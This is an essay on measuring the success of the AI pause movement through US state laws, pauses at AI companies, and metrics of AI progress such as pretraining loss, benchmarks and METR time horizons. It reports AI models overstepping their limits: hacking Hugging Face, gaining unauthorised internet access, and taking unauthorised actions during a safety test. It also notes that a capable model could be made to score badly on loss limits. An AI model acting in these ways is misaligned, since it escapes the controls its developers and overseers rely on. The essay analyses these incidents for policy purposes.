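In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Sanders' office described the proposal as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. According to a forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill begins by citing warnings from AI scientists and company leaders, the 2023 open letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. These citations are unusually direct evidence that the movement's documents reached the people who write bills, though they don't prove that the documents persuaded anyone.

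Congress has not passed that bill either, but some local governments have acted. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking water wells. The same month, Tucson's council refused to annex land for a large data centre, partly because of the water and electricity it would use. These are among the few times a government has stopped part of the AI industry's expansion, and the people who demanded these decisions were mostly worried about their water and bills.

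The Tucson developers kept looking for a way to build outside the city. A single refusal usually moves or delays a project, so refusals restrain training only if enough places refuse to make computing power scarce. Opposition to data centres can, however, attract voters from both parties, since Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both share it. Support for slowing AI has been losing that bipartisan appeal.

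### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* says the order relied on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts in federal broadband funding. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a legislature from passing one.

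Schumaker's levels fit the Senate vote poorly because the movement gained nothing new from it. A better fit is the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi's distinction, described by Giugni, between proactive effects, in which a movement wins new advantages, and reactive effects, in which it prevents new disadvantages. Stopping the ten-year ban was a large reactive success, since the ban would have blocked most of the state laws described here. Many groups deserve credit for it, including state attorneys general and child-safety campaigners, who had their own reasons to protect state laws.

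State laws remain under threat because Congress could still pass a national law that overrides them. Whether campaigners should welcome such a law would depend on what it put in their place.

### Do small laws help or hinder a pause?

People who want a pause disagree about laws like SB 53. Those who support them think reporting duties and audits start to build what a pause would need, such as legal definitions of a frontier model, officials who understand the technology, and a habit of telling the government when something goes wrong. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, said it had "raised the floor" for later laws.

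This hope has precedents. Amenta and colleagues cite American laws against job discrimination, which created a federal commission that brought the civil rights movement extra resources and legitimacy. They also note that regulatory agencies sometimes extend their work without new legislation. But those laws already banned discrimination. SB 53 bans nothing comparable, and it doesn't require companies to report publicly on a model until they release it. Of the measures now in force, the EU's notice requirement and its power to order a model off the market look most like parts of a pause.

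The opposing view is that small laws make continued development look acceptable and use up the political will for anything stronger. Connor Leahy similarly criticizes people who want a halt but campaign for something milder. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) says that the law will help build public trust while continuing to encourage innovation. A campaigner who thinks the public should not trust AI companies could reasonably see that as a loss. SB 53 also includes plans for a public computing cluster for AI research and prevents California's cities from passing their own rules on frontier models.

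Older research gives critics some support. Amenta and colleagues warn that governments sometimes grant a symbolic benefit mainly to reassure voters. Giugni summarises Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's argument that governments make concessions during unrest and usually withdraw them once it subsides. Their argument concerned welfare payments, which a government can cut quietly. A reporting law may be harder to repeal, but officials can quietly fail to enforce it.

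The record since SB 53 does not fit either account perfectly. New York and Illinois passed laws of their own, and within a year members of Congress had proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. If small laws exhausted political will, there should have been a lull instead. But Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, so alarming news may have renewed political will faster than legislation used it up. Even so, the record is evidence against the view that one modest law satisfies politicians for long.

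Critics have better evidence that a weak law can limit what other states pass. Hochul used California's text to replace a stronger New York bill, which would have been harder if California had passed nothing. But Illinois then went beyond that text by adding audits, so the limit did not hold everywhere. The laws seem to have helped other states pass similar ones, without yet bringing any state closer to restraining AI training.

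Legislators' response to stricter bills would be better evidence. If those who supported SB 53 or SB 315 become more likely than similar legislators elsewhere to support limits on training, the laws are probably building support for stricter ones. If they say that the existing rules are enough, or companies use their compliance to argue against new ones, critics have the better case. Researchers could also tell half of a survey sample about the new laws, then ask everyone whether they support a pause. Much lower support among those told about the laws would suggest that small wins reduce the demand for bigger ones.

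Some of this evidence will arrive soon. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the serious incidents that companies report, and another state department must recommend whether to change which developers the law covers. The audits in Illinois will come later. If an auditor finds that a company broke its own safety plan, the state can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, but the company can continue training. The legislators' response will show whether they consider the fine sufficient or think the state needs the power to make the company stop.

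## Success as concessions from AI companies

An AI company can stop training its models without waiting for legislation. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each did so for short periods, and in November Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next large training run. Both companies gave their own reasons, mainly the security of their systems and the behaviour of their models.

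These pauses count as concessions because a concession here is any change in an AI company's conduct that the movement wants, whatever its cause. People who fear the next model get the same six-week delay whether the chief executive acted out of conviction, worry about hackers or fear of regulation. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next. A company that pauses to fix a security hole will resume once it thinks the hole is fixed, and campaigners will have little say over the date.

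### Holding Google DeepMind to its word

The campaign whose demand most closely matched a company's later actions did not call for a pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading developers promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in the assessment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. PauseAI accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaking its promises and organised a protest. In August 2025 the group published a letter, signed by about 60 British politicians, to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive.

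The letter asked for a timetable for safety reports and for details of who had tested each model and when. TIME, which broke the story, found that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

PauseAI's British group cites this sequence in its account of its achievements. Criticism may have influenced Google, which did for the new model what critics had faulted it for not doing with the old one. But Google had already agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test models before release, and the institute had its own reasons to press for access. The access also didn't slow anything down, because the institute can't hold back a model.

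The campaign was easy to support because its letter only asked a company to keep a written promise. Politicians could sign it without taking a view on pausing AI. This tactic depends on companies continuing to make promises specific enough that people can tell when they have been broken.

### A request from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, people working at the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

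The statement didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later. At least one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wanted more. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he compares the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

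People with such different views could sign the same text partly because "pacing" is vague. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which could include stopping them for years. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

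The statement got a mixed response from people who had been calling for more caution. David Krueger, an AI researcher who had spoken at PauseAI's London conference in 2025, shared the signatories' worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. He told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand over control of that process to a system that wasn't clearly aligned, or reliable in pursuing the goals its makers intended. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought such agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously.

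The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that other, harsher critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling and of seeking rules that would favour their own companies. These critics also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals. This is a good reason to want common rules, but the companies also had a commercial one. In the two months before the statement, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, with few published rules. Companies in that position would benefit from a more predictable system even if they weren't afraid of AI.

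Signing the statement did not change how the companies trained their models, so it was not a concession in itself, but it was a marked change of position. No leading laboratory had agreed to the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and three years later two of them publicly supported creating the means to slow down. PauseAI's second condition for a pause is that elites agree pausing is the responsible position, whereas the signatories had agreed only that it should be possible.

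### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused first, after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several overlapping pauses. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters when they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared, but smaller training runs and tests continued.

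The post cites both the attack and the abilities of an upcoming model, Astra, as reasons for the pause. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. According to Nolan, some outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack itself might have reached that level. OpenAI had already pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls, so the pause may have been partly a matter of keeping that pledge.

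OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and says that stricter security delayed its frontier research. But the company needed these safeguards anyway, because a model that attacks other companies' servers is a legal and commercial problem for its owner.

Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a popular commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story?" The timing makes the attack a likelier cause of OpenAI's pause. Two days after the statement, Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the attack forced the company to pause training.

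A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

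The second incident is a reason to doubt that OpenAI can judge on its own when it is safe to resume. In August the company had announced stronger barriers between its riskier experiments and the internet. A month later a model got past whatever barriers were in its way. PauseAI's argument for an outside agency rests on this kind of error, although a slower restart might not have prevented the incident.

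### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the announcement. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued.

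This was separate from Anthropic's release delay, though some news reports confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

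The announcement included a small limit on recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long.

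Amodei did not present any of this as agreement with the pause movement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In September he had written that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He changed his mind about slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

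Amodei called the six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The delay may have cost little, or investors may have liked a company that looked careful. But the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend.

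A reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of their training. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Even with a real delay, Anthropic could have given up little if its chips had other useful work to do. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to see Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision.

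### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The Next Web reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and now commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts.

Anthropic's old promise was closer to PauseAI's demand than any of the 2026 pauses were, because it made training depend on safety and set no date for resuming. Its two large weaknesses were that it covered only Anthropic and let the company decide what was adequate. Still, outsiders could hold Anthropic to it, as British politicians held Google to the promises it made in Seoul.

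In November Anthropic in effect applied the old rule once. It decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of safety than it had reached, and waited. This went beyond matching its competitors, none of which had announced a similar delay. A campaigner might reasonably prefer the promise Anthropic broke to this voluntary delay, since nothing commits the company to wait again. But the delay did stop pretraining for six weeks, and a promise that a company drops when it becomes inconvenient was perhaps never worth much.

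The withdrawal featured in the strongest public criticism of Anthropic that year. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and people who want AI to advance faster. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

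On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at the protest. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait, a much weaker measure against the same danger. The protest probably didn't cause the delay in pretraining, which Anthropic had planned to begin that month.

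The delay did not win over all of the company's critics. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of Amodei's proposals for legislation but rejects the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the field can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that such a company also pulls them towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

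Amodei and the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree about what the time is for. Amodei believes that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, so a few weeks spent on security and alignment could be enough to continue responsibly. The institute's leaders believe that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. If they are right, six weeks of better engineering will not make it safe to build.

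### The pauses beside the demands

| Demand or pause | Length | Coverage | Outside verification | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | At least six months | Every laboratory able to train beyond GPT-4 | Required | Six months have passed |
| PauseAI | No fixed end | Frontier training worldwide | An international agency | Proof of safety, and democratic control |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | A review of the attack | Its own judgement |
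| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Training of its unreleased models | A review of the incidents | Its own judgement |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Eleven days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | None known | Its own judgement |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Possible through embedded evaluators | Its own judgement |

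The longest of these pauses with a stated length is six weeks, less than a quarter of the six months requested in 2023. But length may be the easiest gap to close, because Anthropic can extend its delay.

A bigger problem is that the pauses did not cover the whole industry. The two summer pauses probably overlapped for a while, so in August two of the leading developers may have stopped part of their training at the same time. That is the closest the industry has come to the joint halt that the open letter called for. But the two companies had not agreed to stop together, each could restart when it liked, and nothing restrained their American or Chinese competitors.

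Verification was also weak. OpenAI and Anthropic gave details of their summer training pauses only after much of the time had passed, too late to reassure a rival deciding whether to stop as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to review what had gone wrong at both companies, but such a review does not confirm that training has stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

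Anthropic's November delay was better in this respect. The company announced the delay while it was still in progress, and had by then given METR and two other organisations roughly the same access to its systems as an employee. Amodei had written in September that such evaluators should verify whether a company keeps its commitments. They may be able to tell whether pretraining starts early. Rivals and the public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to report what they saw.

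None of the pauses gave anyone outside the company a say in when it should end. OpenAI and Anthropic set their own standards and judged whether they had met them. This is the main difference between these pauses and what the movement wants, and a longer pause would not remove it.

### Response or preemption

Gamson considered a challenging group accepted if its opponent consulted it, negotiated with it, formally recognised it, or gave its members places inside the opponent's own organisation. No leading AI company is known to have negotiated the terms of a pause with PauseAI or the Future of Life Institute. When OpenAI and Anthropic wanted outside help, they turned to technical groups such as METR. Amodei brought up the 2023 proposal mainly to say it had been premature.

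The movement asked for frontier training to stop, and two companies did somewhat less of it for several weeks. Partial gains like this can count as new advantages, as they did for the Townsend movement. A strict observer could instead see no new advantages and call the outcome collapse, because no company met the terms of any demand. The AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days supports the stricter view.

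The best fit is therefore preemption, in which a group gains advantages without being accepted, although the advantages here are small. Google's decision to give the UK AI Security Institute early access also counts as preemption if the letter influenced it. Google did part of what critics wanted without, as far as is known, involving PauseAI in the decision.

Gamson's category of preemption describes an outcome regardless of motive, although in ordinary speech to preempt something is to head it off. A pause by AI companies would be scored the same whether they wanted to avoid stricter rules or were frightened of their own models.

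There is a good case that the fear was real. The companies paused after their models attacked real systems, and they accepted delays and moved staff to fix the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. OpenAI has said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

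Amodei has gone further and asked for laws that would bind his own company. He favours blocking the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, and suggests Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would more likely ask for a weak national law that overrode the states.

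The argument that the companies acted defensively rests largely on timing. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses while reportedly preparing to go public. Anthropic's November delay came less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters turned against the AI industry, and the incoming Democratic majority in the House had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global pause was a genuine call to slow down.

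The evidence that the companies were really afraid is stronger, at least for the summer pauses. Both had just discovered that they couldn't fully control models they were training or testing, and would have had to stop some of that work even if nobody had campaigned for a pause. The November delay is harder to judge because no incident forced it. In both cases, the companies decided how to respond to the danger without involving the campaigners who had warned about it.

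The score depends on who counts as part of the movement. If employees such as Gao do, the case for acceptance is much stronger, because their chief executives and chief scientists signed the same statement and the companies endorsed it. The result would look more like a weak form of full response. But most of the signatories Wildeford spoke to didn't want a pause, so counting all 1,200 as part of the movement would exaggerate its influence inside the companies.

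## Success as slower AI progress

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026, but those pauses would matter little to someone who cares about results if AI kept advancing just as fast. Many people outside the movement therefore prefer to judge it by whether AI progress has slowed. This test looks fairer than the others because nobody has to decide who speaks for the movement or what a letter asked for.

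Slower AI progress could mean slower than in earlier years, or slower than it would have been if nobody had campaigned for a pause. Good measurements are enough to settle the first comparison, but the second also requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without the campaign. Both answers depend on what the observer measures.

### Five measures

| Measure | What it records | How it could show a slowdown that isn't real |
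|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Operations used to train a model | Developers find methods that need fewer operations |
| Release dates | When customers can use a new model | Companies keep their best models for internal use |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts unseen text | Developers improve models in later stages of training |
| Benchmark scores | Success on a fixed set of problems | Models approach the maximum score |
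| Task length | How long people need for tasks that a model can do | The testers run out of long tasks |

Computing power is the easiest of the five to write into a law, and California's SB 53 uses it to decide which developers to cover. But developers keep getting more out of each operation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could get the same result with about 2 percent of the computing power needed in 2019. The largest of these training runs was ten million times smaller than SB 53's threshold, so the figures may differ for frontier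 models. Still, a government that froze the size of training runs would probably slow progress without stopping it.

Release dates are public, but they partly reflect business decisions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Several small releases can add up to the same improvement as one large release, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Release dates can also hide progress. When Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, it could still use its models internally.

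### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

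In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and proposed that developers use loss in shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the average probability (geometric mean) that OpenAI's newest model gave to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and about 17 percent a year afterwards.

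This is striking evidence that AI is speeding up, but the steeper line is based on less than ten months of releases. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small sample of text, and that the graph may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

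In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, some of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog, and the pace may not last.

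A larger problem is that pretraining is only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Judged by loss alone, and leaving aside the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI would seem to have nearly paused at GPT-4, the 2023 letter's limit, until 2026, even though its products clearly kept improving.

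On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned against relying on loss alone to set limits. Companies under such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. They could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any normal text would be infinite, and it would score as the worst model ever built. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

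### Test scores

Benchmarks are closer to what most people mean by capability, but models can quickly reach the maximum score. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, Mowshowitz reported, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent. Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the top score on that setup can no longer rise, however fast AI advances.

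Benchmark scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks, which delays the point at which models reach the maximum score. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on this index, on a separate mathematics index and in the length of tasks that models can complete. The likely cause was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

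A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

Individual companies have also sped up at different times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks help from AI probably explains much of Anthropic's acceleration but found no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check this explanation. In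 *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic may simply have got the same boost a year later.

Loss and the Epoch index even differ on when AI sped up. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index began to rise faster in early 2024, just when people were saying that progress from pretraining had stalled. In 2026 OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while the Epoch index and a similar one did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem.

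### Task length

METR also measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to Understanding AI, the horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 and three hours for GPT-5. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in early 2026, already half of what *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had forecast for the best model at the end of the year.

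Hours of work are easier to understand than index points, but the recent figures are shaky. METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. METR described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans would affect the results. A large systematic error could change a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model rated at twelve hours might really manage five, or twenty-eight. But the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Such errors therefore seem to matter little for measuring the speed of progress, although ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias from METR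 using more skilled people on the harder tasks.

### Why capability has no agreed unit

AI researchers have no unit of capability that works like the watt, which measures an engine's power whatever journeys it makes. A model's loss depends on the text researchers choose, its benchmark score depends on the questions, and its time horizon depends on the tasks and the people who attempt them.

The scales are also partly arbitrary. Epoch AI set its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores can rank models, but nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 170 would be as large an advance as the rise from 130 to 150.

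The same data can show progress speeding up or slowing down, depending on the scale. Suppose the best model's time horizon grows from one hour to two, then to four, then to seven over three years. The yearly gain rises from one hour to two to three, which looks like acceleration, but the growth rate falls from 100 percent in the first two years to 75 percent in the third, which looks like a slowdown. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of time horizons, which treats steady doubling as constant speed. That is a sensible choice, but an observer should choose the scale before looking at the results.

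Nevertheless, the evidence fairly consistently suggests that AI progress is no slower than in earlier years. OpenAI's loss is falling faster than it did in 2023, the main capability indices have been rising faster since 2024, and scores on WeirdML V2 have risen at least as fast as before. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were advancing quickly and getting harder to measure. If success means that AI advances more slowly than it did before the 2023 letter, the movement has failed.

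### From a pause to a delay

To compare events with a world without the campaign, an observer needs to estimate delay, which is how much later a given capability arrives than it otherwise would have:

delay = arrival date with the measure − arrival date without it

A pause, a law or another measure might slow developers down, but a six-week pause does not necessarily delay AI progress by six weeks. Suppose developer A would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and developer B would reach it in month 12.5. If A alone pauses for six weeks (1.5 months), it reaches the capability in month 13.5. B still reaches it in month 12.5, so the world gets it half a month later than it would have. A two-year pause by A would cause the same half-month delay, as long as B carried on as planned.

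| What happens | A arrives | B arrives | Delay of first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 12 | Month 12.5 | None |
| A pauses alone | Month 13.5 | Month 12.5 | Half a month |
| Both pause all work | Month 13.5 | Month 14 | One and a half months |
| Both pause training but continue research | Month 12.5 | Month 13 | Half a month |

In the last row, researchers are assumed to find better methods during the pause, which save each developer a month once training restarts. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. Belrose warned about this build-up, which could return a company almost to its original course. A capability due during the pause might then arrive six weeks late, while one due two years later might arrive almost on time. Any estimate of delay therefore needs to specify which capability is delayed.

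### Anthropic's six weeks

The AI Futures Project made this kind of estimate for Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days for the delay to dangerous capabilities, or about 6 percent of the length of the pause. The figure comes from the project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasts vary widely because nobody knows the right values for many of the model's inputs.

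The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Its researchers can still run smaller experiments, use existing models to write code, improve those models with reinforcement learning, and look for methods that will make the postponed run more effective. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If so, losing six weeks of pretraining would not delay Anthropic much.

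Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. METR's analysis suggests another reason the figure may be too low. If pretraining has recently become as important at Anthropic as it seems to be at OpenAI, six weeks without a large run could delay progress more than it would have in 2024. Anthropic might also extend the pause. But no one can yet check the model against a real case in which AI took over most AI research, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

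Even if the estimate of two to three days is right, it applies to one training run at one company, so it doesn't show that every six-week pause is nearly worthless. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research and development itself as soon as possible, which would stop the work that makes up for the lost training time. The estimate also leaves out any safety work Anthropic does in those six weeks.

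### Measures that add up

A short wait applied to every new model can add up to a longer delay. Lifland estimates that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait in force while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The second delay is longer because more models, each with its own wait, come before that milestone.

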